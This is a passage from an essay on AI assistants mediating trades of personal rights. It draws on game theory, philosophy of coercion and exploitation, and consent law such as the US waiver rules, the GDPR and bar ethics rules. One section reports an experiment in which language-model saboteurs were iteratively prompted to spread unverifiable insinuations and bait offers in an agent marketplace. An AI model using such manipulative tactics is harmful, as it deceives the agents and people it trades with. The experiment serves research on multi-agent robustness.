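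The paper proves that being open to renegotiation doesn't weaken people's positions, as long as they expect no one to punish them for it. It also proves that each person is always willing to renegotiate far enough to get at least their lowest payoff from any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, that payoff is 1. The guarantee doesn't help Alice and Bob, because blue and yellow is also efficient and gives Bob 0. Their programs could still move them from blue and green to red and yellow, but only if both proposed it.

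All of this assumes that each program can read the other exactly and that neither owner can overrule their program afterwards. A short contract written in code can come close to meeting these conditions, but nobody can yet look at a large language model's weights and reliably predict what it will do.

### A marketplace that votes on its mediator

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) let AI agents design a mediator for themselves. Eighteen agents, all running the DeepSeek-V3 model, traded three goods for 200 rounds. Each agent could produce only one of the goods. It lost 1 for every unit it produced and gained 3 for every unit it consumed of the other two. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing.

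Before trading began, each agent proposed what the mediator should do when both sides delegated a trade and when only one did. The mediator could carry out the trade on the proposed terms, split any difference, or cancel. The agents voted by approving as many designs as they liked, and the winning design applied to every trade. They then decided trade by trade whether to delegate. If both sides did, neither could cheat. Ng and Shen compared this with seven other conditions, and in all of them gradually added "trolls" programmed always to cheat, until 16 of the 34 agents were trolls.

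| Mechanism | What it adds to free communication | Total utility per honest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A mediator that can carry out trades | 1556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents can drop partners and seek new ones | 1352 |
| Governance | A regulator that warns, fines and suspends | 1288 |
| Communication only | Nothing | 1209 |
| Contracts | A penalty of 6 for breaking a signed deal | 1130 |
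| Reputation | A public trust score | 1105 |
| Courts | Complaints, with a fee for filing | 852 |
| Sanctions | Agents can pay 1 to make another lose 3 | 685 |

Contracts did much worse here than in CoopEval. Agents rejected 723 of the 4,817 contracts and let another 725 expire. They broke 21 percent of the 3,330 that came due. Honest agents gained little from a penalty they did not intend to incur, and arranging it took several extra steps. Ng and Shen conclude that preventing a breach works better than punishing one, and that ease of use matters. They also link higher trading volume to higher welfare, but this only partly explains the ranking, because agents who could only talk made 12,563 trades, compared with 8,330 under mediation.

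They then replaced the programmed trolls with saboteurs driven by the same language model, and improved the saboteurs' instructions over six versions. In the most damaging version, the saboteurs mentioned real trades and added insinuations that no one could check, such as that a partner was saving its best prices for somebody else. Together with a flood of bait offers, this cut honest agents' utility by 13 percent, but the market kept working.

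The result is encouraging, but each condition had only one run. The first and crudest version of the saboteurs raised honest agents' utility by 14 percent, so a change of 13 percent may be mostly noise. Agents also read in their prompt that delegation was their "strongest tool against defection", which probably encouraged them to use it. The vote took place in the first round and the trolls arrived from round 51, so the experiment did not test whether hostile voters could get a bad design adopted.

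### Whether a mediator that enforces must also watch

These methods need very different amounts of control and information.

| Method | What someone must control | What someone must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty or damages | The offender's money | Whether each side kept the deal |
| Repetition | Nothing beyond one's own moves | What the other side did last time |
| Delegation with a fixed plan | The moves of those who delegate | Who delegated |
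| Pareto Mediator | The moves of those who delegate | Everyone's submitted moves, and the preferences of those who delegate |
| Renegotiating programs | The owner's move | The other program's code |
| Marketplace mediator | Delivery by both sides | Who delegated, and the terms of the trade |

A mediator can enforce a deal without watching anyone if it carries out the promised act itself and nothing remains to be done afterward. In Ng and Shen's market, the goods change owners and neither side owes anything more. Few rights trades are final in this way. Software could delete a customer's review when the refund arrives, but the customer can post it again the next day, and Alice can hire another painter. A promise to refrain from something, such as playing music after eleven, has to hold every night, so the mediator would need to control the speakers or be able to hear them.

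AI makes it much cheaper to monitor whether people keep an agreement. The agents that Obadia describes would verify agreements as well as negotiate them. An assistant with access to Prude's e-reader could record how long he spent on each page, at almost no cost. Cheaper monitoring does not answer Sen's objection, which was not about the cost of enforcement. It may make the problem worse, because people could start to enforce bargains about private life that they would once have left to trust.

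For Alice and Bob, an assistant can propose the trade without surveillance, since each can see the other's house. In the book case, it should tell both men that nobody will check, and let Lewd decide whether to trust Prude's promise.

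## Coercion and the situation an offer starts from

The methods that hold people to a deal work just as well when one of them agreed out of fear. A penalty would keep Alice's house red even if Bob got her to sign by threatening to break her windows. This is why the argument's fifth premise requires free consent. But everyone who bargains is under some pressure from what will happen if there is no deal, so we need a way to tell which pressures make consent unfree.

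### A choice at knifepoint

One winter evening in 1971, three men stopped Basu, then a student, on a road at Delhi University. One of them drew a knife and asked for his watch. Basu thought for a few seconds, handed it over and, as he recalls, thanked the man. He had a choice between his life and a cheap, unreliable watch, and both he and the robber were better off than if he had refused.

Basu had a right to both his watch and his life, and the robber made him give up one to keep the other. Everybody would call this coercion, so picking the best available option can't be enough to make a choice free.

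Bad options alone also don't establish coercion. Suppose a worker takes a dangerous, badly paid job because he would otherwise be unemployed and very poor. Some social scientists say that he had no real choice. Basu thinks we can't tell without knowing more, but he would treat the choice as voluntary if he had to decide on these facts alone. In *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kiener reports that almost all theorists think only a person or group can coerce someone. On that view, poverty by itself doesn't coerce the worker, but someone who wrongfully closed off his other options may have coerced him.

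### Three starting points for the same deal

A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they accept. Both definitions need a starting point from which to measure better and worse. Basu shows why the choice of starting point matters by imagining an evening walk through a dangerous neighbourhood. He has a 50% chance of getting home safely, which is worth 100 to him, and a 50% chance of losing everything he is carrying, which is worth 0, so he expects 50 when he sets out. On the way, a mugger demands only his watch, which is worth 40, but would take everything if he refused. He hands over the watch and gets home with 60.

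| Starting point | Value | What losing only the watch amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback (what he gets if he refuses) | 0 | A gain of 60 |
| Expectation when he set out | 50 | A gain of 10 |
| Moral baseline (what he is entitled to) | 100 | A loss of 40 |

Basu did better than he expected, but most people would still say the mugger coerced him, so they must be measuring from 100. Basu chose to take a risky walk, but he did not agree to be robbed.

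In a 1969 article, the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished what a person expects to happen from what he is entitled to. In his example, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what the slave is entitled to. Nozick chose between the two baselines by asking which the slave himself would prefer, and critics objected to letting the recipient's preference decide. Always comparing a proposal with what the recipient is entitled to avoids that objection and still classifies the slave owner's proposal as a threat.

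A drawback of a moral baseline is that two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether someone used coercion. In Liberty Matters' *What Makes an Exchange Voluntary?*, the economist Michael Munger describes a man with a gun who gets another man to hand over a wallet. It looks like robbery, but the man with the gun might be a police officer recovering the wallet from a thief. Some philosophers would rather define coercion without moral terms, so that an officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces the suspect, though with good reason. That is a sensible use of the word, but Kiener notes that these philosophers often admit they need a value judgement to explain when coercion makes consent invalid, which is the question that matters for a rights trade.

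The moral baseline permits much hard bargaining. If Bob says he will keep his house green unless Alice paints hers red, he is only proposing to do what he may do anyway. Alice would like a yellow house next door, but she has no claim to one. The philosopher Michael Gorr took a stricter view in 1986. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, if Jones disapproved of Smith's television watching and Smith proposed to change his habits for a fee, Gorr would count the proposal as coercive. Most trades based on nosy preferences would then be coercive too. Gorr's view seems too strict, since Smith may watch what he likes and Jones is no worse off for hearing the proposal.

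Blackmail is harder to classify. Suppose Bob threatens to report Alice's unlicensed extension to the council unless she paints her house red. He has a right to report it, but some theorists who use a moral baseline still consider such a proposal illegitimate because the report has no proper connection with the demand. It also matters whether Bob cares about the extension, because if he would report it only to get his way, he gives up nothing by keeping quiet.

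Some wrongful threats are too small to invalidate consent. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer held that a proposal coerces only if it is wrongful and the victim is entitled to give in to it. If someone threatens to cut off your arm unless you damage a car, you may be entitled to damage it, but a threat to trample your flowers does not entitle you to kill someone. If Bob threatened to trample Alice's flowers, she could probably refuse and claim compensation afterwards. Her consent to a red house might therefore stand, but Bob would still have wronged her by threatening her.

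### The landlord who stays within his rights

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argued that other people's actions make a choice involuntary only if they had no right to act that way. On this view, people who stay within their rights coerce nobody, however poor the options they leave each other. *Problems With the Notion of Freedom and Voluntariness in Right Libertarianism* (Wysocki, 2020) restates an objection from the philosophers G. A. Cohen and Serena Olsaretti. Nozick wanted to show that free markets are just because people trade in them voluntarily. If "voluntarily" only means that nobody violated anyone's rights, then trades in a market that respects rights are voluntary by definition, and the argument is circular.

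The definition also leaves open when someone has given up a right. Suppose a stranger takes your computer and pays £10 a week into your bank account. Whether he violated your rights depends on whether you agreed. We can avoid this circularity by establishing what people are entitled to before any deal, then asking whether someone threatened to leave them with less.

Basu thinks people can coerce others while staying within their rights. In his example, a village labourer trades with a merchant, and a landlord offers the labourer a job. The landlord announces that if the labourer refuses, he will boycott the merchant for as long as the merchant trades with the labourer. The landlord's business is worth more to the merchant than the labourer's, so the merchant would stop trading with the labourer.

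For example, suppose that trading with the merchant is worth 20 to the labourer, and that the job itself leaves him 19 worse off, counting both its wage and the effort it takes.

| | From the landlord | From the merchant | Labourer's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No landlord in the village | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| The labourer refuses the job | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The labourer takes the job | −19 | 20 | 1 |

The labourer takes the job because 1 is better than 0. The landlord gets cheap labour and the merchant keeps both customers, so all three do better than if the labourer had refused. Yet the labourer is 19 worse off than if there had been no landlord. The landlord and the merchant may each trade with whomever they like. Basu compares the job offer to the mugger's, and mentions the American Helms-Burton Act as a threat of the same form, since it is meant to control Cuba by threatening other countries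 that trade with Cuba.

A defender of Nozick could reply that the labourer had no right to the merchant's business, which the merchant could have withdrawn for any reason. Basu's conclusion does depend on treating 20 as the labourer's moral baseline, and he acknowledges that this is a moral position. But the labourer can make a narrower claim, that nobody may break up a trade both parties want in order to force him into a different one. This claim doesn't oblige the merchant to trade with him. If it is sound, the landlord has violated the labourer's rights, and Nozick's principle can be kept by adding this right to those it recognises. Without that right, the principle allows a bargain in which the landlord demands something for removing a problem he created.

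The philosopher David Zimmerman reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. He held that even an offer can be coercive if the person making it is keeping the recipient from something better, as when someone offers a badly paid job while preventing the worker from looking elsewhere.

### The tug and the £1,000 rope

In the 1903 case *The Port Caledonia and the Anna*, the master of a vessel in danger asked a tug for help, and the tug's master demanded £1,000 before he would pass a rope. The vessel's master accepted, but an English court later set the agreement aside and allowed the tug £200.

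The tug's master had not put the vessel in danger, and even at £1,000 a rescue may well have been better than a wreck, so the case looks like exploitation rather than coercion. Coercion means threatening to leave someone with less than they are entitled to, while exploitation means taking an unfair share of the gain from a deal that may still leave them better off than no deal. Wertheimer held that exploitation is wrong because its terms are unfair. He proposed judging fairness against the price a competitive market would have set, since neither side can dictate terms in such a market.

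On this account, if the tug could rightly have steamed past, it is hard to see how rescuing the vessel at too high a price could be wrong, since the vessel is better off than if the tug had ignored it. Ferguson (2024), in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, assumes that in an emergency like this the tug could not rightly have left. If so, its master had a duty to help, so "pay or I go" was a threat to do wrong, and the demand was coercive after all. Many libertarians deny that there is such a duty, or at least that anyone may enforce it. If there is none, the master made an offer on bad terms. Classifying this case therefore also requires a moral baseline, because we have to know whether a vessel in distress is entitled to help.

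Ferguson also argues that unfair terms alone do not wrong someone whose consent is otherwise valid. Suppose a tenured academic takes a badly paid side job to fund her photography. She knows the terms and could easily do without the money. Ferguson sees no reason why she could work for nothing or for a fair wage, but not for something in between. This seems right, and it also applies to rights trades. Alice may paint her house red for nothing, so she may also do it for less than she could have got, provided nobody forced her.

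English courts have dealt with rescues at sea by examining the price. In the Court of Appeal case *Lloyds Bank Ltd v Bundy* (1974), Lord Denning summarised the rule: a court enforces a salvage agreement unless it is manifestly unfair and unjust, in which case the court decides what is fair. Under *Connolly v. The Steamship Dracona*, a Canadian case about a tug and a stranded ship, the ship must prove that the price was exorbitant and that the tug extorted it. Lennox-King's *Laying the Mark to Port and Starboard* contrasts the salvage rule with the contract law of duress, under which courts consider only how the parties reached their agreement. The special rule makes sense at sea because every ship that needs rescuing agrees under pressure, so no salvage agreement would stand if pressure alone voided it.

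The remedy also differed from the remedy for robbery. The court reduced the tug's payment but did not eliminate it. If Basu's robber had been caught, a court would have made him return the watch and awarded him nothing for sparing Basu's life.

### Unequal bargaining power

Munger calls an exchange "euvoluntary", or truly voluntary, if outsiders have no business interfering with it. In an essay for AIER, an American free-market institute, he lists six conditions that together are enough for this:

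- The parties accept the convention of ownership.
- They accept the convention of exchange.
- Neither regrets the deal.
- It imposes no costs on outsiders.
- No human action coerces either party.
- There is no large disparity in their bargaining power.

The last condition can fail even if nobody has done anything wrong. Guzmán and Munger (2019), in *A Theory of Just Market Exchange*, explain that the disparity is between the parties' fallbacks, not their wealth. For the disparity to exist, the weaker party must face disaster without the deal, while the stronger party has a far better alternative. In their example, a starving peasant can sell a kidney to a wealthy American woman whose husband has already offered her one of his. The woman can dictate terms because she does not need the peasant's kidney. If she had no other donor, she would be just as rich but in a much weaker position.

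Under their rule, the stronger party must bargain as if the weaker one had a better fallback. In one version, a fallback is too low if it is less than some fraction β of the stronger party's. Suppose β is 1/2, and the fallbacks are worth 100 and 20. The lowest fair fallback is 50, so the weaker party has to gain at least 30 from the deal. If the deal creates a gain of 60, they can haggle over the other 30. If it creates only 25, the weaker party should get all of it. The stronger party is also not allowed to walk away from a deal that would produce a gain. Libertarians would set β near 0 and egalitarians near 1, and the theory does not specify which value is right.

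Guzmán and Munger prefer this to Wertheimer's market price, which can be unreasonable in an emergency. A captain who sells a spare anchor at sea for the port price makes a loss, because the ship also gives up protection for the rest of the voyage. Market price has a more basic problem as a benchmark for rights trades, because Alice's freedom to paint her house blue doesn't have one.

A deal that fails Munger's conditions may still be a good one. The peasant's sale is not euvoluntary, but Guzmán and Munger would permit it, because blocking it would leave his family to starve. (They assume for the sake of argument that people may sell kidneys.)

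Courts have sometimes treated inequality itself as a reason not to enforce a contract. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), an American court refused to uphold a standard-form contract, reasoning that freedom of contract best suits people who are roughly equal economically. Basu replies that if courts void contracts because one side is rich and the other poor, the rich will stop signing contracts with the poor, who will then struggle to get loans and much else. He does not think unequal power is enough by itself to justify voiding a contract, though he accepts other limits on free contract, including one based on how outsiders are affected when many people sign the same kind of agreement.

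His reply works against a general rule of that kind, but much less well against a narrow one. In the Bundy case, an elderly farmer had pledged his only asset, a house worth about £10,000, as security for £11,000 to support his son's failing company. The bank gave the company only a short respite in return. Denning wanted to release the farmer under a general principle of "inequality of bargaining power". But he required much more than inequality, including grossly inadequate terms and some undue pressure or influence on a person who had no independent advice. Under his principle, a homeless man who agreed to a high rent would still have to pay it, and a lender that offered the poor decent terms would have little to fear. The other two judges also released the farmer, but on the established ground of undue influence.

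Munger's AIER essay also discusses the story in Genesis where Esau, exhausted from the fields, sells his birthright to his brother Jacob for bread and stew. Munger notes that Jacob turned an ordinary family meal into a sale and that their bargaining power was very unequal, but he still thinks Esau should be free to value his birthright as he likes. Whether the sale was coercive depends partly on whether Jacob owed his brother a meal. If he did, the sale was coercive because Jacob was threatening to withhold something Esau was entitled to. Otherwise, Esau had the right to make the trade, even though it was a terrible one.

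### What a mediator must know about the fallback

Suppose Bob has been letting his dog into Alice's garden every night. He tells their assistant that he will keep the dog in if Alice paints her blue house red. Alice would rather have a red house and no dog than a blue house and the dog, and Bob would love to see her house red, so the deal is a Pareto improvement over their fallback. But Bob was already obliged to keep his dog out of Alice's garden. He gives up nothing he was entitled to, and he gets a red house next door in return for ending a wrong. If the assistant presents this as a fair exchange, it helps to legitimize the wrong by treating Bob as entitled to demand something for stopping his trespass.

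The Pareto test cannot detect this, because it only compares the deal with what will happen otherwise. The Pareto Mediator has the same weakness, since it guarantees people no more than they would get from the moves that everyone submits. If the landlord submits his boycott as a move, the labourer's guarantee is 0 instead of 20. If a mediator always started from the existing fallback, people would also learn that they could get better deals by making their neighbours worse off before negotiating.

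Before it calls an offer a gain for both sides, a mediator therefore needs answers to several questions about the fallback:

- What will each party actually get without a deal? (A party may invent a threat to get better terms.)
- Did one party create the other's bad fallback, and would that party still carry it out if no bargain were possible? Bob would paint his house green anyway because he likes green. The landlord would have no reason to boycott the merchant.
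- Does the fallback include a wrong, or the withholding of something that one party owes the other? The slave owner would go on beating the slave if no bargain were possible, so the previous question would not expose him.
- Does the person with the bad fallback have another way out, such as a court or a different rescuer?

The mediator often will not know who is entitled to what, as with the flatmates who disagree about music after eleven. It can still tell them that a deal would improve on the present situation, but it should add that this does not settle who was in the right.

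Even when the mediator is sure that the fallback is wrongful, keeping the offer from the victim may do more harm than passing it on. Ferguson discusses a case from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis in which one person finds another in a pit and could save them without losing anything, but demands an exploitative price. The demand is wrong, but leaving the person to die would quite plausibly be worse. An assistant on the endangered vessel should likewise have relayed the tug's demand and added that a court might later reduce the price. In the less urgent case of the dog, the assistant should tell both neighbours that Bob has to keep the dog out of Alice's garden whatever colour she paints her house.

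## What valid consent to a rights trade requires

Alice can agree to a red house without any threat from Bob and still not know what she is giving up. The argument's fifth premise therefore also requires her consent to be informed. For consent to be valid, the person has to be capable of making the decision, have the relevant facts and understand them. She has to agree to something specific, without undue pressure, and she may need a way to change her mind. Most of these conditions also apply to buying a coat, but the standard for each is higher when someone waives a right.

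### Why a waiver needs more than a purchase

Someone who gives up a right may learn what it was worth only years later, whereas someone who buys a leaky coat finds out the first time it rains. A tenant who signs away her right to quiet may not mind until she has a baby. She may also not have known she had the right, in which case any payment for it looks like free money.

The other side often knows more about what a right is worth. Suppose a firm dismisses 100 older workers, and 5 of them could each win $60,000 for age discrimination. Only the firm knows which 5. The average worker's claim is worth $3,000, so $5,000 for a promise not to sue looks generous. But offering that to all 100 workers would cost the firm $500,000, and their claims are worth only $300,000 in total. The firm does better to make the offer only to the 5 workers with good claims, who then each give up $60,000 for $5,000.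 Getting the offer is therefore evidence that a worker should refuse it, but she can recognize this only if she knows how the firm chose her.

The mistake is also hard to correct. The EEOC, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, explains that a court first decides whether the worker's waiver is valid and, if it is, dismisses her claim.

### What American employers must do before a worker waives a claim

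In the *Older Workers Benefit Protection Act* (1990), the U.S. Congress turned most of the elements of consent into steps that a court can check. A worker's waiver of age discrimination claims is "knowing and voluntary" only if the agreement meets at least these conditions:

- The worker, or the average worker eligible for the offer, could be expected to understand how it is written.
- It refers specifically to rights or claims under the age discrimination law.
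- It does not cover claims that arise after she signs.
- She receives something beyond what the employer already owed her.
- The employer advises her in writing to consult a lawyer.
- She has at least 21 days to consider it, or 45 if the employer is making the offer to a group.
- She can revoke it for at least 7 days after signing, and it takes effect only when that period ends.

With a group offer, the employer must also disclose the job titles and ages of everyone eligible or selected, and the ages of people in the same jobs who were not. A worker may be able to tell from that list whether the firm singled out older staff, which she could not tell from her own letter. If the two sides later dispute whether the employer met the conditions, the employer must prove that it did.

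Under a rule like the one about payment, Bob could not get Alice's waiver in exchange for keeping his dog out of her garden, since he already owed her that.

### Capacity, information and understanding

The Act's conditions don't include a check on whether the worker is fit to decide. Mediators have to pay more attention to this because they meet people during a dispute. Under the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), drawn up by the American Bar Association and two other American organisations, mediation rests on self-determination, meaning that each party makes a free, informed and uncoerced choice. If someone has trouble following the options, the mediator should look for changes that would let that person take part. The Association of Family and Conciliation Courts' *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025) go further, requiring the mediator to see each party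 alone to assess whether they can decide for themselves, and to ask about obstacles such as abuse, drug use, poor literacy and money troubles.

Capacity to consent depends on the decision and the moment. Alice can choose a paint colour on almost any day, but an hour after a shouting match with Bob she may be in no state to sign a ten-year promise. An assistant that knows her only through text could miss cues that a human mediator would notice in person.

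Giving people the facts is difficult when the mediator learned them in confidence. Suppose Bob tells the assistant privately that he is selling his house in the spring. The next owner can paint it any colour, so Alice would be giving up blue in exchange for one winter of yellow next door. Under the 2005 standards, a mediator may not pass on what Bob said in a private session without his permission. The North Carolina State Bar's comments on *Rule 1.7 Conflict of Interest* address a similar problem for lawyers with more than one client. If one client refuses to allow a disclosure that another needs for an informed decision, the lawyer cannot properly ask the other to consent.

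The assistant should likewise ask Bob for permission to tell Alice about the sale, and drop the proposal if he refuses. This will rule out some deals that Alice would have accepted anyway. But an assistant that went ahead would get her agreement by withholding the fact most likely to change her mind.

These rules do less to secure understanding than any other element of consent. A worker can understand a plainly worded waiver, but the wording doesn't show that she did, and most people have clicked "I agree" under terms they never opened. Under the North Carolina comments, a written record is mainly meant to impress on clients that the decision is serious and to avoid later disputes. In most cases the lawyer still has to talk the client through the risks and alternatives.

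An assistant can easily check whether Alice understands the deal, which she could sign a form without doing. In a minute, it could ask her what colours she would be allowed to use next year if Bob went back to green, and explain the deal again if she got the answer wrong.

### Specific terms and freedom from pressure

Alice can make a specific promise to paint the house red at the next repainting. A promise to respect Bob's reasonable wishes about the street is too vague, because she can't tell what she has given up until he wishes for something. A request for consent can also be buried in a longer document. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires a company to keep the request clearly separate from the other matters in a written declaration and to put it in plain language. Like the American employer, the company must be able to show that the person agreed.

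Pressure can come from the mediator as well as from the other party. The 2005 standards forbid mediators to undermine anyone's self-determination to raise their settlement rate or fees, and advise against fees that depend on the result. The 2025 family standards forbid mediators to put any pressure on parties to settle. The mediator must tell the parties that they can turn down any proposal, including the mediator's own. The mediator should also offer them time to reflect before they sign and advise them to have an independent lawyer review the agreement.

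The American and European rules seem to conflict on payment. Congress requires the worker to get something for her waiver. Under the European regulation, anyone judging whether consent was free must take "utmost account" of whether a company made a service conditional on data it did not need for that service. The discount Krier's health insurer offers for influence over a customer's shopping is the kind of payment Congress would want, but a European regulator might ask whether the customer had a real choice.

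Both concerns are sound. The worker could get nothing for a valuable claim, and the customer could lose a service she needs unless she gives up something unrelated to it. People trade rights to get something in return, so a mediator can't treat compensation in itself as a sign of pressure. It should look at what happens to the person who refuses. If Alice says no to Bob, she keeps her blue house and everything else she had before.

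### A way out

A right to change one's mind is in tension with the fourth premise, that the parties can keep the deal. The American legal model gives the worker a week to revoke, after which the agreement binds her. Nothing takes effect during that week, so revoking does the employer little harm. The neighbours would also need to wait until the revocation period ended before acting on their deal. Otherwise, Alice could paint her house red on the first day, Bob could revoke on the sixth, and she would be left with a red house beside a green one.

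European data law allows people to withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting was. A company's earlier use of the data remains lawful. The European Commission's *What if somebody withdraws their consent* gives the example of a reader who cancels a newsletter after a year. The publisher then has to delete the personal data it collected for the subscription, including its profile of the reader's interests.

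This rule would wreck the deal if applied directly to the houses, because Alice could withdraw the day after Bob painted his house yellow and go back to blue. A notice period would solve the problem if either neighbour could end the arrangement with a month's warning and both then repainted on the same day. Leaving would take each of them from 2 to 1, so neither would gain by leaving as a trick, but someone who had come to hate red could still get out. Bob might reasonably want Alice to pay for his paint if she leaves. That would make leaving harder than joining, which the European rule forbids for data, but it seems fair between two people who have both spent money on the deal.

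Some waivers cannot be undone. If Alice lets Bob read a private letter, she can withdraw permission to read it again, but he will still know its contents. The other elements of valid consent then matter more, and a waiting period before he opens the letter protects her far more than any right to withdraw afterwards.

### Advice from someone who also serves the other side

Congress wanted workers to hear from a lawyer before signing. The American Bar Association's rules for lawyers suggest that an assistant serving both neighbours may be unable to advise each of them. Under its *Rule 1.7 Conflict of Interest*, a lawyer may represent clients whose interests conflict only if the lawyer reasonably believes that each client will get competent and diligent help, the law allows the arrangement, the clients are not bringing claims against each other in the same proceeding, and each client gives informed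 consent, confirmed in writing.

The North Carolina State Bar adds that a lawyer may help several people set up a business together, but may not represent several parties to a negotiation if their interests are "fundamentally antagonistic". Flatmates on good terms could therefore probably share a lawyer to settle a dispute about music, but Alice and Bob probably could not, even if both agreed to it.

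The American Bar Association's *Rule 2.4 Lawyer Serving as Third-Party Neutral* provides for a different role. A neutral helps people who are not clients, and must tell those without a lawyer that nobody is representing them. In *A Lawyer's Duties to Avoid Misleading Communications* (2025), the association's ethics committee says that lawyers who mediate should not tell a party that a settlement is in her best interest, because she may think the mediator's job is to protect her. They may give her truthful information that makes it obvious whether settling is in her interest. They may also predict how a court would rule, but should not present an unfavorable prediction as a reason why settling is best for her.

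The committee also holds mediators to a higher standard of honesty than the lawyers on either side. A party's own lawyer may play down how far the client would compromise, since everyone expects some bluffing in a negotiation. People have no reason to be on guard against a neutral mediator, so a lawyer-mediator may not say "this is the best offer the opposing party will make" if that is untrue.

An assistant with two hostile principals is like a lawyer with two clients, but it can properly act only as a neutral mediator. It should tell them this before it proposes anything. It can explain to Alice what the exchange involves, remind her of what she said about yellow, and leave the decision to her. When the trade involves something more important than paint, she needs advice from someone who does not also serve Bob, which could be a second assistant.

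The parties also have to accept the AI itself. Under the 2025 family standards, a mediator should use large language models only with the parties' informed consent. The Virginia Judicial System's *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technology* recommends letting people opt out of a mediation if the technology makes them uncomfortable.

### Whether an assistant can consent for its principal

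Suppose two neighbours, Alice and Bob, each have their own assistant, and the assistants negotiate overnight. Whether Alice or Bob has consented to the result depends on what authority each gave their assistant.

| Authority | Alice's instruction | What she knows when she agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Make any deal that leaves me better off | Neither the rights involved nor the terms |
| For a class of deals | You may trade my house colour, one repainting at a time, if Bob changes his | The right and the limits, but not the exact terms |
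| For each deal | Bring me the terms and I will decide | The right and the terms |

People regularly give others, such as fund managers, standing authority over their money, and they can later see what it cost them. Lawyers are much stricter about giving up legal claims. In *Aggregate Settlements* (2009), the New York City Bar Association concluded that clients who share a lawyer and want to settle together cannot give the lawyer complete authority to settle, or agree in advance to accept what a majority decides. Each client has to approve the actual terms after learning about the claims involved and what everyone else will pay or receive. The highest courts of Louisiana and New Jersey had already reached the same view.

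The association gave two main reasons. The first is that a lawyer with many clients might favour some over others, and a client who sees the terms can refuse them. This reason is weaker if Alice has an assistant of her own. The second, which still applies, is that before negotiations start, nobody knows enough about the eventual deal to explain its risks, so informed consent in advance is "virtually a contradiction in terms". An instruction to make any deal that leaves Alice better off has the same flaw, and it also lets the assistant decide what "better off" means.

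Authority to make a particular class of deals is easier to defend than open-ended authority. The North Carolina comments on consent to a lawyer's future conflicts of interest distinguish open-ended consent, which is ordinarily ineffective, from consent to a particular type of conflict that the client already knows. A flatmate who has lived with loud music for a year knows what another hour of it is like, so she could sensibly let her assistant accept music until midnight on Fridays in return for a week's washing-up, with the right to cancel from the following week. Letting it trade away her right to complain to the landlord would not be sensible if she has never needed to complain and does not know what a complaint could achieve.

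European lawmakers have been arguing over a version of this for websites. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting people give or refuse consent to data use through automated signals, such as those sent by a browser. According to McDermott's *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms*, the aim was to reduce "cookie consent fatigue". The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) welcomed the idea. The EU Council, which represents national governments, removed it from its position in June 2026, after what *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying* (PPC Land, 2026) describes as intense industry lobbying.

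Letting software refuse a trade on someone's behalf is much safer than letting it accept one. If it wrongly refuses for Alice, she misses a deal but keeps her right and can still accept later. If it wrongly accepts, she may find out only when she needs the right. So an assistant can have wide standing authority to refuse trades, like the pianist's assistant that turned away offers for her practice time, but much narrower authority to accept them.

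Suppose that both assistants have standing authority and agree overnight on red and yellow for the next ten years. Alice did not know that anyone could make such a promise for her. If the agreement binds her, she has lost her right because of what a program inferred about her preferences, much as she would under Gibbard's rule. If it is only a draft until both neighbours approve it, neither has lost anything, because neither has acted on it yet.

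If Alice authorizes her assistant to make a class of deals, Bob also faces a risk. He may paint his house and then discover that her assistant had no authority to promise more than one repainting. His assistant should therefore be able to check which rights Alice's assistant may trade and for how long, without learning what price she would accept.

Asking people to approve each deal protects them only if there are few deals. Bryan's question about the 20,000-page contract applies here on a smaller scale. If Alice gets forty requests a day, she will learn to press "yes" without reading, and her approval will mean no more than standing authority did. The assistant can keep requests rare enough for her to read by settling trivial matters within a class she has authorised.

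### The objection that these rules block good deals

Reading, waiting and taking advice all add to transaction costs, so some small trades are no longer worth making. A dismissed worker with rent due on Friday may want the money now, but the week she has to revoke the agreement, which is meant to protect her, delays the payment. Defenders of freedom of contract would call this paternalistic, since she is an adult and understands her own finances.

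These rules mostly restrict the other side. The employer must write clearly and disclose the ages, but the worker may still accept a poor offer. The charge of paternalism is fairer where people cannot opt out of the protection. A well-informed client in New York may want to be bound by a majority vote, because otherwise one client in 1,000 could block a settlement the other 999 want. The New York City Bar Association acknowledged this problem but held that protecting clients from bad settlements and unfair shares matters more. It discussed the problem rather briefly, given how much delay one holdout can cause. However, the New York rule does allow a court to approve a settlement instead.

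Mediators have made a similar complaint about the American Bar Association's 2025 opinion. *ABA Opinion 518*, an article in the Connecticut Law Tribune, replies that nothing in the opinion prevents an ethical mediator from helping people reach a fair settlement. The reply is convincing as far as false statements go, because a party has not knowingly accepted a settlement that depends on her believing a falsehood about the other side's best offer.

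Congress also required less of employers when the worker is likely to know already that she has a claim. If she has gone to court or filed an age discrimination charge with the EEOC, the employer has to give her only a "reasonable" time to consider a settlement, and the fixed periods of 21 and 7 days do not apply.

AI should make careful consent easier. An assistant can explain a waiver in words Alice understands, answer her questions at any hour and keep a record of what it told her, though a program that patient could also talk her into the deal. For one repainting, a short message and a night to think it over would be enough. Before giving Bob permanent control of her colour, she should have weeks to consider it, advice from someone who does not work for him, and a chance to revoke her consent before he buys the paint.

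## Harm to others and rights that should not be tradable

A red house beside a yellow one may suit Alice and Bob but annoy everyone else on the street. The argument's sixth premise excludes deals that harm outsiders. Schwartz and Sepe accept the same condition in their defence of free contract, *Freedom of Contract at Common Law*.

Read literally, this condition would block almost every deal, because nearly every economic action leaves some third party at least slightly worse off, as Neeman (1999) points out in *The Freedom to Contract and the Free-Rider Problem*. The harm from one odd pair of houses is so small that a mediator could reasonably ignore it, but ignoring small harms becomes risky when thousands of people make the same kind of deal.

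### Basu's large-numbers argument

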